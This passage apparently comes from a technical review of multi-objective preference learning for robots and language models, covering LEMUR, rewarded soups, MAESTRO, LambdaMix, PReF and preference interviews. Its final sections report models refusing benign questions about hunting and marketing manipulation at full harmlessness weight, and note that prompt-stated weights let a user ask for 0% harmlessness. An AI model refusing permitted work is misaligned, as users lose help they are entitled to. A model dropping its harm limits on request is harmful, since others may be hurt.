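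LEMUR is for several teachers who want different things. Suppose a customer gives the delivery robot's speed a weight of 0.6, and the building manager gives it 0.4. LEMUR learns a separate reward model for each person and treats each person's preferences as an objective. It then trains six policies that give the two people different amounts of influence, and each person can pick a favourite. In this example, every compromise between the two leads to B, so training several policies would add little.

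For each question, the standard version of LEMUR also tells the scripted teacher which weights to judge by, using a weight vector drawn close to the teacher's own. The program therefore has to know each teacher's trade-off in advance. Adikari and colleagues describe this step as an optional way to reduce the number of answers needed, and they tested a version without it. That version learned one overall score per teacher from plain comparisons, without weights. On a simulated running robot, it still improved steadily for both teachers, but with lower and more variable returns. It deserves more attention than the main version because it uses only the kind of answer a person can give.

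The main tests used four simulated tasks, with two scripted teachers in each. LEMUR came closest to an agent trained on the teachers' true utilities. Its hypervolume was clearly higher than that of Mu and colleagues' method on the hopping robot (3.67 million against 2.27 million), and the two were within one standard deviation on the other three tasks. Each teacher's score was the best recent result from any of the six policies, so the two scores could come from different policies. This put MORAL and the other single-policy methods at a disadvantage, because they had to satisfy both teachers with one policy.

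A separate test on the running robot scored each method's best single compromise, giving extra weight to the less satisfied teacher. LEMUR scored 4,886 and the method of Mu and colleagues scored 3,313. This is better evidence that LEMUR finds good compromises. The two teachers in this test had similar preferences: one weighted the objectives 0.6 and 0.4, and the other reversed those weights. When Adikari and colleagues changed the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, LEMUR still got over 90% of the return of the agent that knew the true utilities.

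They also checked whether averaging the parameters of two finished networks, one per teacher, could replace joint training. The network halfway between the two scored 820 for the first teacher and 498 for the second, while a network only a fifth of the way along scored 2,332 and 1,485. Getting a compromise apparently requires training for it or alternating between the finished policies.

In the only test with people, two teachers each watched 200 pairs of short videos of the running robot, in under 30 minutes. The resulting gaits looked different, with long bounds for one teacher and a low crouch for the other, and LEMUR produced a policy in between. But both teachers had co-written the paper, and they followed written instructions, one to prefer fast running and the other calm movement. The test shows that people can give enough answers in a reasonable time, but not that the program can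 discover what somebody wants, because everyone involved already knew what each teacher was supposed to prefer.

### What the program finds out about the user

The methods differ most in what they take as given:

| Method | Told the user's weights? | What it learns from this user | Who answered in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Thompson sampling, GUTS | No | Comparisons of average outcomes | Simulated users |
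| MORAL | No | Comparisons of runs | Simulated users |
| Mu and colleagues | Yes, in every question | What the objectives are | A script |
| LEMUR, standard version | Yes, approximately | What the objectives are | Scripts |
| LEMUR without weights | No | Comparisons of runs | Scripts |

It may be best to ask about the objectives and the trade-off separately. Anyone who can watch a video can say which run is faster, and an expert can say which is safer. Adikari and colleagues similarly point out that ordinary operators can see whether a robot arm picked up an object, but judging wear on the machine takes an expert. The program could learn the objectives from these people and ask the owner only about the trade-off, where 20 or 30 answers may be enough. LEMUR without weights can't divide the work like this because each teacher's score already contains a fixed trade-off. A teacher who changes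 their mind has to start answering again.

### When preferences shift during use

GUTS and MORAL both treat all the user's answers as evidence of one unchanging preference. Suppose the robot's owner has chosen B over D ten times. The robot then moves from a warehouse to a hospital, and the owner's weight on speed drops from 0.5 to 0.2. In the earlier model, with a sensitivity of 1 and weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally likely at first, the owner would have to choose D over B nine times before the program assigned a higher probability to 0.2 than to 0.5.

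The program can adapt faster if it gives older answers less weight. If each new answer cuts the weight of all earlier ones by a fifth, three choices of D are enough. But the program then never has more than about five answers' worth of evidence, so its estimate stays rough even for an owner whose preferences never change.

A bigger problem is that the program may not ask at all. Interactive Thompson sampling stops asking questions once its draws agree, and using B every day gives it no evidence about whether the owner still wants B. Forgetting would have to depend on time as well as on new answers, so that the program slowly becomes less sure and starts asking again. Asking an occasional routine question would also work. Either way, the owner has to keep answering questions for as long as the robot is in use.

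Once the program detects a change, it needs a policy for the new weight. MORAL has trained only one policy, so it would have to resume training. A network that takes weights as an input can switch at once, which Mu and colleagues consider a major advantage. They suggest that the operator of an energy store could put more weight on cost when prices peak, and that a car could put more on safety in bad weather. These changes have visible causes, so a program could also keep a separate estimate of the weight for each situation, and the user wouldn't have to state a new one every time.

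Changes without a visible cause are harder to recognise. An owner with an unchanged weight of 0.5 would pick D over B about 18% of the time in this model, so a single surprising answer could be a slip or the first sign of a new preference. The program can find out by asking again soon, preferably with a different pair of policies so that the owner doesn't just repeat the last answer.

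## Language models: adjustable trade-offs and questions in plain words

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is therefore a policy too, whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. Most developers train it on human ratings, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model $r$ to their answers, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. They then train the language model $\pi$ to maximise

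$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) - \eta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the reply. The second term is a penalty of strength $\eta$ for drifting away from $\pi_0$, the model before this training.

The raters may care about helpfulness, harmlessness, brevity and much else, but $r$ is a single number. *One Model for All* (2026) says that this commits the model to a "developer-chosen average preference". But the developer may not have chosen that average deliberately. Suppose half the people rating the delivery robot's policies give speed a weight of 0.2 and the other half give it 0.8, and all have a sensitivity of 1. A reward model fitted to their answers to "B or D?" would give speed a weight of 0.38, and one fitted to "A or B?" would give it 0.62. Nobody chose these weights, which differ only because the raters saw different pairs. Both weights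 lead to B, although D would suit the first group better and A would suit the second group better.

### Averaging the parameters of several models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, object that engineers fix these trade-offs before training. Training a separate model for every weight vector would avoid this, but at great expense. They instead train one model per objective, all from the same starting point, and average the models' parameters $\theta_i$ using the user's weights:

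$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

This isn't guaranteed to work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses. The first is that the merged model scores at least as well on every objective as the weighted average of the separate models' scores, which is what a mixture of those models would get. If the engineer could merge the robot's policies A and D in equal parts, the result would need to score at least (6, 5).

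The second, much stronger hypothesis is that the merged models form a Pareto coverage set, so merging A and D would also have to produce something as good as B.

They tested both on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one task it summarised news, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. Merging two models gave nearly the same range of trade-offs as training many models on different weighted sums. The area the policies failed to cover was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for separate training. On summaries of Reddit posts, merging did slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186 for separate training.

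Rame and colleagues explain that the method needs a good shared starting point and fails for networks trained from scratch. This may partly explain why Adikari and colleagues got poor results from averaging two networks for a running robot.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) ran a stricter test. They trained 7-billion-parameter models at helpfulness and harmlessness weights spaced 0.2 apart, and merged neighbouring models to reach the weights in between. They then compared each merged model with one trained directly for the same weight. Excluding the midpoint, the average gap was 1.11 points on helpfulness and 1.18 on harmlessness. Using the nearest trained model instead of merging gave gaps of 1.06 and 2.32.

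Merging and direct training showed no detectable difference in five of the ten comparisons, but merging fell well short of direct training on helpfulness at a weight of 0.9. Each model was trained only once, so chance could explain some of the gaps. Merging seems good enough for a first look at a trade-off, but a user who has settled on one may do better with a model trained for it.

### Training one model for every weight

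A language model can also take the weights as part of its prompt. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) start each prompt with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. During training, their program, MAESTRO, draws a weight vector for each prompt and rewards the model with the weighted sum of its scores.

The result depends on which weights the program draws. Lee and colleagues let an adversary choose the distribution:

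$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim \text{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha})}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}(\theta,\mathbf{w})\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{J}(\theta,\mathbf{w})$ lists the average scores of replies written for weights $\mathbf{w}$. The parameters $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ of the Dirichlet distribution control whether the drawn weights are near the extremes or the middle. The adversary keeps moving the distribution towards weights with low utility, so the model trains more on those weights.

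They compared MAESTRO with rewarded soups and four other methods on Llama-2-7B. One of the four trains a separate model for each of eleven weight vectors. Bone Soups merges models that were each trained on a mix of rewards, Panacea puts the weights into small matrices added to the network, and Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt. The table leaves out the separate models. It shows results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a collection of prompts that includes many risky requests. The average utility is what users get if they state their weights and the model acts on them.

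| Method | Hypervolume | Average utility | Training time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 20.12 |

Training the eleven separate models took 101.94 GPU hours. MAESTRO's lead in average utility is more persuasive than its lead in hypervolume, because average utility measures what users gain. The top of the ranking also stayed the same when Lee and colleagues scored the replies with reward models that no method had trained on, but Rewards-in-Context did much worse. On a summarisation task whose two objectives hardly conflicted, MAESTRO came only third in average utility.

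The adversary targets low utility, which is questionable because low utility doesn't mean that the model has anything left to learn. Even if the robot had a perfect coverage set, an owner with a weight of 1/3 would get a utility of 6.67 and one who cares only about speed would get 10. The adversary would focus on the first owner, although no policy could serve them better. Regret would be a better target, though it is harder to compute. In tests on two pairs of objectives, the approach still matched or beat each of three fixed distributions, none of which did well on both pairs.

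Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, build the weights into the network. Their method, LambdaMix, leaves the original parameters $W_0$ of each layer unchanged and adds one small adapter $B_iA_i$ per objective:

$$W(\mathbf{w}) = W_0 + c\sum_i w_i\,B_iA_i$$

where $c$ is a constant. This resembles rewarded soups, but the adapters learn together. In training, the same weights mix the adapters and determine how much each objective counts in the reward, so each mixture learns from its own replies.

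They tested eleven settings of the weights on Qwen3.5-9B, again for helpfulness and harmlessness:

| | LambdaMix | Weights in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness at equal weights | 5.59 | 5.38 |
| Harmlessness at equal weights | 8.49 | 8.16 |
| Range of helpfulness across settings | 1.93 | 0.30 |
| Range of harmlessness across settings | 1.98 | 0.38 |
| Hypervolume | 0.874 | 0.776 |

For every setting of every competing method, some setting of LambdaMix was better on both objectives. That benefits any user who wants more of both, whatever the shape of their utility function. LambdaMix needed one training run with 32,000 replies, while training five separate models took 160,000. When Karouzos and Aletras held either the adapter mixture or the reward weights fixed during training, the range of helpfulness fell below 0.14. But on another model, Olmo 3 7B, a method that switches between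 separately trained adapters had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix.

Putting the weights in the prompt barely changed the replies here, yet MAESTRO relies entirely on it. Nobody has compared MAESTRO with LambdaMix directly, and their experiments used different models, data and training algorithms. One plausible explanation is that prompts steer a model well only if its training covers the right weights.

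In LambdaMix, one point of harmlessness can also be worth more on one prompt than on another at the same weights, because the program rescales each objective's scores within every group of replies it compares. Users would have to find their preferred setting by trying it, and single replies can mislead them. Asked about manipulation techniques in marketing, the model refused at full weight on harmlessness and got a harmlessness score of 10.6. At equal weights it explained artificial scarcity and scored 5.8. At full weight on helpfulness it explained misleading price comparisons and scored 7.8, so this reply was rated less harmful than the one at equal weights. The averages over all prompts followed the weights much more consistently, with only one step in the wrong direction on helpfulness and none on harmlessness.

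### Mixing objectives while the model writes

Developers can also leave the trained models as they are and combine their predictions for each token. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, do this with one model per objective. In the standard case, the rule is

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(a\mid s) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(a\mid s)^{w_i}$$

where $a$ is the next token and $s$ the text so far. Suppose a model trained for harmlessness starts its reply with "Sorry" 90% of the time and with "Sure" 10% of the time, and a model trained for helpfulness does so 20% and 80% of the time. At equal weights, the combination says "Sorry" 60% of the time. With a weight of 0.25 on harmlessness, it does so 38% of the time.

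The rule follows from the RLHF formula. The model that maximises this formula for reward $r_i$ gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_0\exp(r_i/\eta)$. Multiplying these models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, gives $\pi_0\exp(\sum_i w_i r_i/\eta)$, which is the best model for the weighted sum of the rewards. This holds for whole replies, so applying the rule one token at a time is an approximation.

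Shi and colleagues report that their method achieves a 12.8% higher overall reward than merging parameters when three objectives are weighted equally. However, it has to run every model for every token, so each reply takes more computation.

Using smaller models as guides reduces the resources needed. *PARM* (2025) trains a single reward model that takes the user's weights as input and steers an unchanged language model as it writes. Earlier systems of this kind used a separate reward model for each objective, and these could conflict because they were trained separately. *UniARM* (2026) extends PARM's approach by combining descriptions of the objectives into one input.

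A simpler approach is to ask an ordinary model for the desired mix. *MATO* (2026) finds that such prompts produce replies that fit users' preferences well but respond poorly to changes in the weights. Methods that need training respond smoothly to these changes, but their replies generally fit less well. MATO handles each preference separately, combines the predictions according to the weights and adjusts the mix during the reply. It reports a better range of trade-offs than the other methods that need no training.

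### Checking that the objectives conflict

A control for two objectives is useful only if improving one tends to harm the other. Tsoi and Dönmez looked for ways to predict this conflict before training. For each of seven pairs of objectives, they measured how often the two favoured different replies, and whether replies from an untuned model that did better on one objective also did better on the other.

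In data rated by people, helpfulness and correctness disagreed on only 2.7% of pairs, and training improved both at every weight, so a user made to choose between them would give something up unnecessarily. Helpfulness and brevity disagreed on 77% of pairs, and the weight controlled a real trade-off between them.

The predictions failed on data rated by GPT-4, where helpfulness and truthfulness seemed compatible but truthfulness fell at every weight. The trained models had started writing very long, repetitive replies, up to about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked the repetition without retraining the models, scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. They can't tell whether the replies improved or the reward model just penalizes repetition. Either way, much of the apparent conflict came from how the model generated its text, so asking users to resolve it would have been pointless.

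### Finding a user's weights from a few answers

All these methods wait for someone to supply the weights. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, find them from comparisons. Their method, PReF, assumes that the reward of user $i$ is a weighted sum of a few base rewards that all users share:

$$r_i(x,y) = \boldsymbol{\lambda}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}(x,y)$$

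The coefficients $\boldsymbol{\lambda}_i$ serve as the weight vector, but they can be negative and don't have to sum to 1. A user who dislikes jokes can have a negative coefficient on humour.

The program learns the base rewards from users' choices, so nobody has to write them by hand. It starts with a table with a row for every user in the training data, a column for every pair of replies, and the user's choice in each cell. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to split the table into one set of numbers describing the users and another describing the pairs. It then trains a neural network to predict the numbers for any pair, and refines both sets together with the Bradley-Terry model. The table must contain different people's answers about the same pairs, which few existing datasets provide, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play most of the users.

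One of their datasets has 84 simulated users, each with two of 14 possible tastes, such as verbose or concise and formal or informal. The program learned eight base rewards from it. GPT-4 labelled some of the main patterns with phrases like "informal vs. formal", which suggests that the program had recovered real differences. However, mixing the base rewards together and adjusting the coefficients to match gives exactly the same predictions, so a single base reward doesn't have to correspond to a single quality.

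For a new user, only $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ is unknown, and fitting it is a much easier problem. The program picks the pair of replies whose difference $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ in base rewards has the highest

$$\sqrt{\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}H^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad H = \rho I + \sum_{s} p_s(1-p_s)\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_s\boldsymbol{\delta}_s^{\top}$$

The matrix $H$ records how much the earlier questions have revealed about each direction, $I$ is the identity matrix, $p_s$ is the predicted probability of the user's answer to question $s$, and $\rho$ is a small constant that keeps the first estimates moderate.

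Suppose there are two base rewards, length and formality, and $\rho$ is 1. The user has answered one question, about two replies that differed by 2 in length. Another question like it would now score about 1.5, while a question about two replies that differ by 2 in formality would score 2, so the program asks about formality. The program can also write suitable replies for the question instead of searching for them. Like information gain, the rule favors questions that reveal more about the user, even if the answer wouldn't change which reply is best.

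With this rule, 15 questions were as useful as more than 40 random ones. Training a separate reward model for one user took over 500 answers to reach full performance. The table shows how often a simulated judge preferred the personalised reply to the original one, for PReF and two earlier methods that also place users in a shared space:

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
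| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

Most of PReF's benefit had therefore arrived after five answers, when it was no better than Variational Preference Learning.

Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers from among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared two replies to each of 30 prompts. The program used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's tastes. For the other 15 prompts, one reply came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of that reply revised to suit the volunteer. The volunteers didn't know that the task had two parts. They preferred the personalised replies 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

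This is encouraging because the volunteers were real people judging replies for themselves, while the base rewards came entirely from simulated users. But the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalisation. Every personalised reply was a revision, and people may prefer revised replies regardless of whom they were revised for. Comparing the personalised replies with replies revised for another volunteer would have settled this. Volunteers also varied widely around the average, with some nearly always choosing the personalised reply and others close to indifferent.

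Fifteen answers also leave the coefficients uncertain. PReF accounts for this uncertainty when choosing questions, but it chooses replies using a single estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises reward factorisation for relying on a single estimate and for estimating each user's weights without using patterns shared across users. It replaces the single estimate with a probability distribution.

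### Asking in plain words

A choice between two replies provides at most one bit of information. To tell 84 equally likely types of user apart, a program needs at least seven such answers, even if the user makes no mistakes. A user who says "keep it short and formal" may reveal as much in one sentence. Plain words can also express preferences that no weight can. If the robot's owner says that safety must never fall below 7, the engineer can rule out A and B, whereas a program that assumes linear utility would never choose C.

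People often can't describe what they want without help. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) points out that users lack perfect insight into their own preferences, and proposes that a language model interview them. In this approach, called generative active task elicitation, the model may ask open or yes-or-no questions or show examples, and it then uses the conversation to predict what the user would want in new cases. The results suggest that an interview can avoid many of the problems of instructions and examples that users write themselves.

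A language model may be good at wording questions but not at choosing them, since it has no explicit record of what is still uncertain about the user. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) uses a Bayesian model to track this uncertainty and pick an informative question, which the language model then puts into ordinary language. In user studies, the combination did better than either component alone.

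More recent systems differ in how much input they need from the user. Karouzos and Aletras mention UserAlign (2025), which uses comparisons to pick a reply from a fixed pool, and self-guided alignment (2026), which infers the user's preferences from the prompt alone. Using only the prompt takes the least effort from the user, but a single prompt may give little evidence of how the user would resolve a conflict between objectives.

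Shenfeld and colleagues provide a rare numerical comparison of written instructions and choices. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries wrote their own instructions for a language model. Replies that followed these instructions beat ordinary replies 61.9% of the time. PReF's replies won 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. A few easy choices may therefore work better than carefully written instructions.

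That comparison favours PReF, because language models both played the participants answering the questions and judged the replies. PReF may have learned quirks that the simulated users shared with their judge. Nobody could follow up on the written instructions either, whereas an interviewer could have asked what the person meant. The result is a reason to ask users something instead of relying on their instructions, but it isn't evidence that comparisons beat a good interview. An interview takes more effort per answer, so a fair test would give both methods the same amount of time.

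### When words, choices and objectives disagree

People's written answers may not help identify their trade-offs at all. Shenfeld and colleagues reproduce the profile of one PRISM participant, who rated the importance of eight qualities on a scale up to 100. She gave the maximum to six of them, including factuality, safety and helpfulness. These ratings don't show which of the six she would sacrifice for another, and they are even less informative than the biased weights that decision analysts get from their clients.

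Her written instructions also ask for concise answers. If she kept choosing the longer of two replies, her choices would conflict with her instructions, and neither is always right. She might value detail more than she realised, or longer replies might merely look more impressive side by side. A program should probably tell her about the conflict and let her resolve it, which is much easier in a conversation than in a series of comparisons.

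Comparisons are also less reliable when the base rewards omit something the user cares about. The seven qualities behind PReF's simulated users are all matters of style, such as length, politeness and humour. Shenfeld and colleagues suspect that this is why some volunteers were nearly indifferent. A user who cares only about correctness could fare worse than those volunteers. If the correct replies in the questions also happened to be longer, the program would infer a preference for long replies and lengthen all its replies, including the wrong ones.

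Adding base rewards is only a partial solution, because each one adds a coefficient to estimate. On PRISM, with 40 answers per user, using more than six brought little improvement. An interview can reveal a missing objective directly, but the model must then be able to act on it. Lee and colleagues found some evidence that this is possible. They trained a model on one pair of objectives, and it also responded to a different pair when they changed only the prompt. Its range was four to five times that of an untrained model. But both pairs included helpfulness, so only one objective was new.

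### What a user should not be able to adjust

A preference for short replies affects only the user, but a reply that explains how to build a bomb can hurt other people. Lee and colleagues use a request for bomb-building instructions to illustrate a prompt that asks for 80% harmlessness. If the weights are written in the prompt, anyone who controls the whole prompt can ask for 0%. Karouzos and Aletras recommend that developers test the available settings for harmful replies before release and restrict them where necessary.

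Users have a legitimate complaint about strict settings, too. Lee and colleagues asked a model which animals a person could hunt for fun. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. At equal weights, it listed some animals and advised the user to check local laws and get a licence. Similarly, the person asking about manipulation in marketing may want to avoid being fooled by it. A developer who fixes one cautious setting for everyone makes the trade-off for these users, which is the problem adjustable models were supposed to solve.

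Tsoi and Dönmez treat the choice of which trade-offs to offer as a question of governance, and would leave it to the people affected. Those affected by harmful replies include people who never use the model. It seems reasonable to let users control style within separately set limits on harm to others. Some qualities are harder to classify as style or harm. One preference in PReF's dataset is for confident replies over uncertain ones, and satisfying it could mislead the user about how reliable an answer is.

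Limiting the weights is a poor way to enforce such a rule. Suppose a regulator requires the delivery robot to have a safety of at least 7. Capping the weight on speed at 0.6 still allows B, with a safety of 6. Capping it just below 1/3 ensures that the robot uses D, but rules out C, which is faster and still safe enough. The regulator should restrict the outcomes instead and let the owner choose among the policies that pass. For a language model, the harmlessness requirement has to apply to each reply rather than to the average, since one dangerous reply can do serious damage even if a thousand others were harmless.

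The same limits have to apply to weights that a program infers. A user who never asks for less caution might still choose the bolder reply in several comparisons, and PReF would adjust the coefficients accordingly. The developer couldn't prevent this by fixing the coefficient for harmlessness, because there may not be one. Each of PReF's base rewards can mix several qualities, so adjusting for a user's apparent taste for informality might also make the model less careful. A separate check on the finished reply, which no user's answers can change, would avoid this problem.
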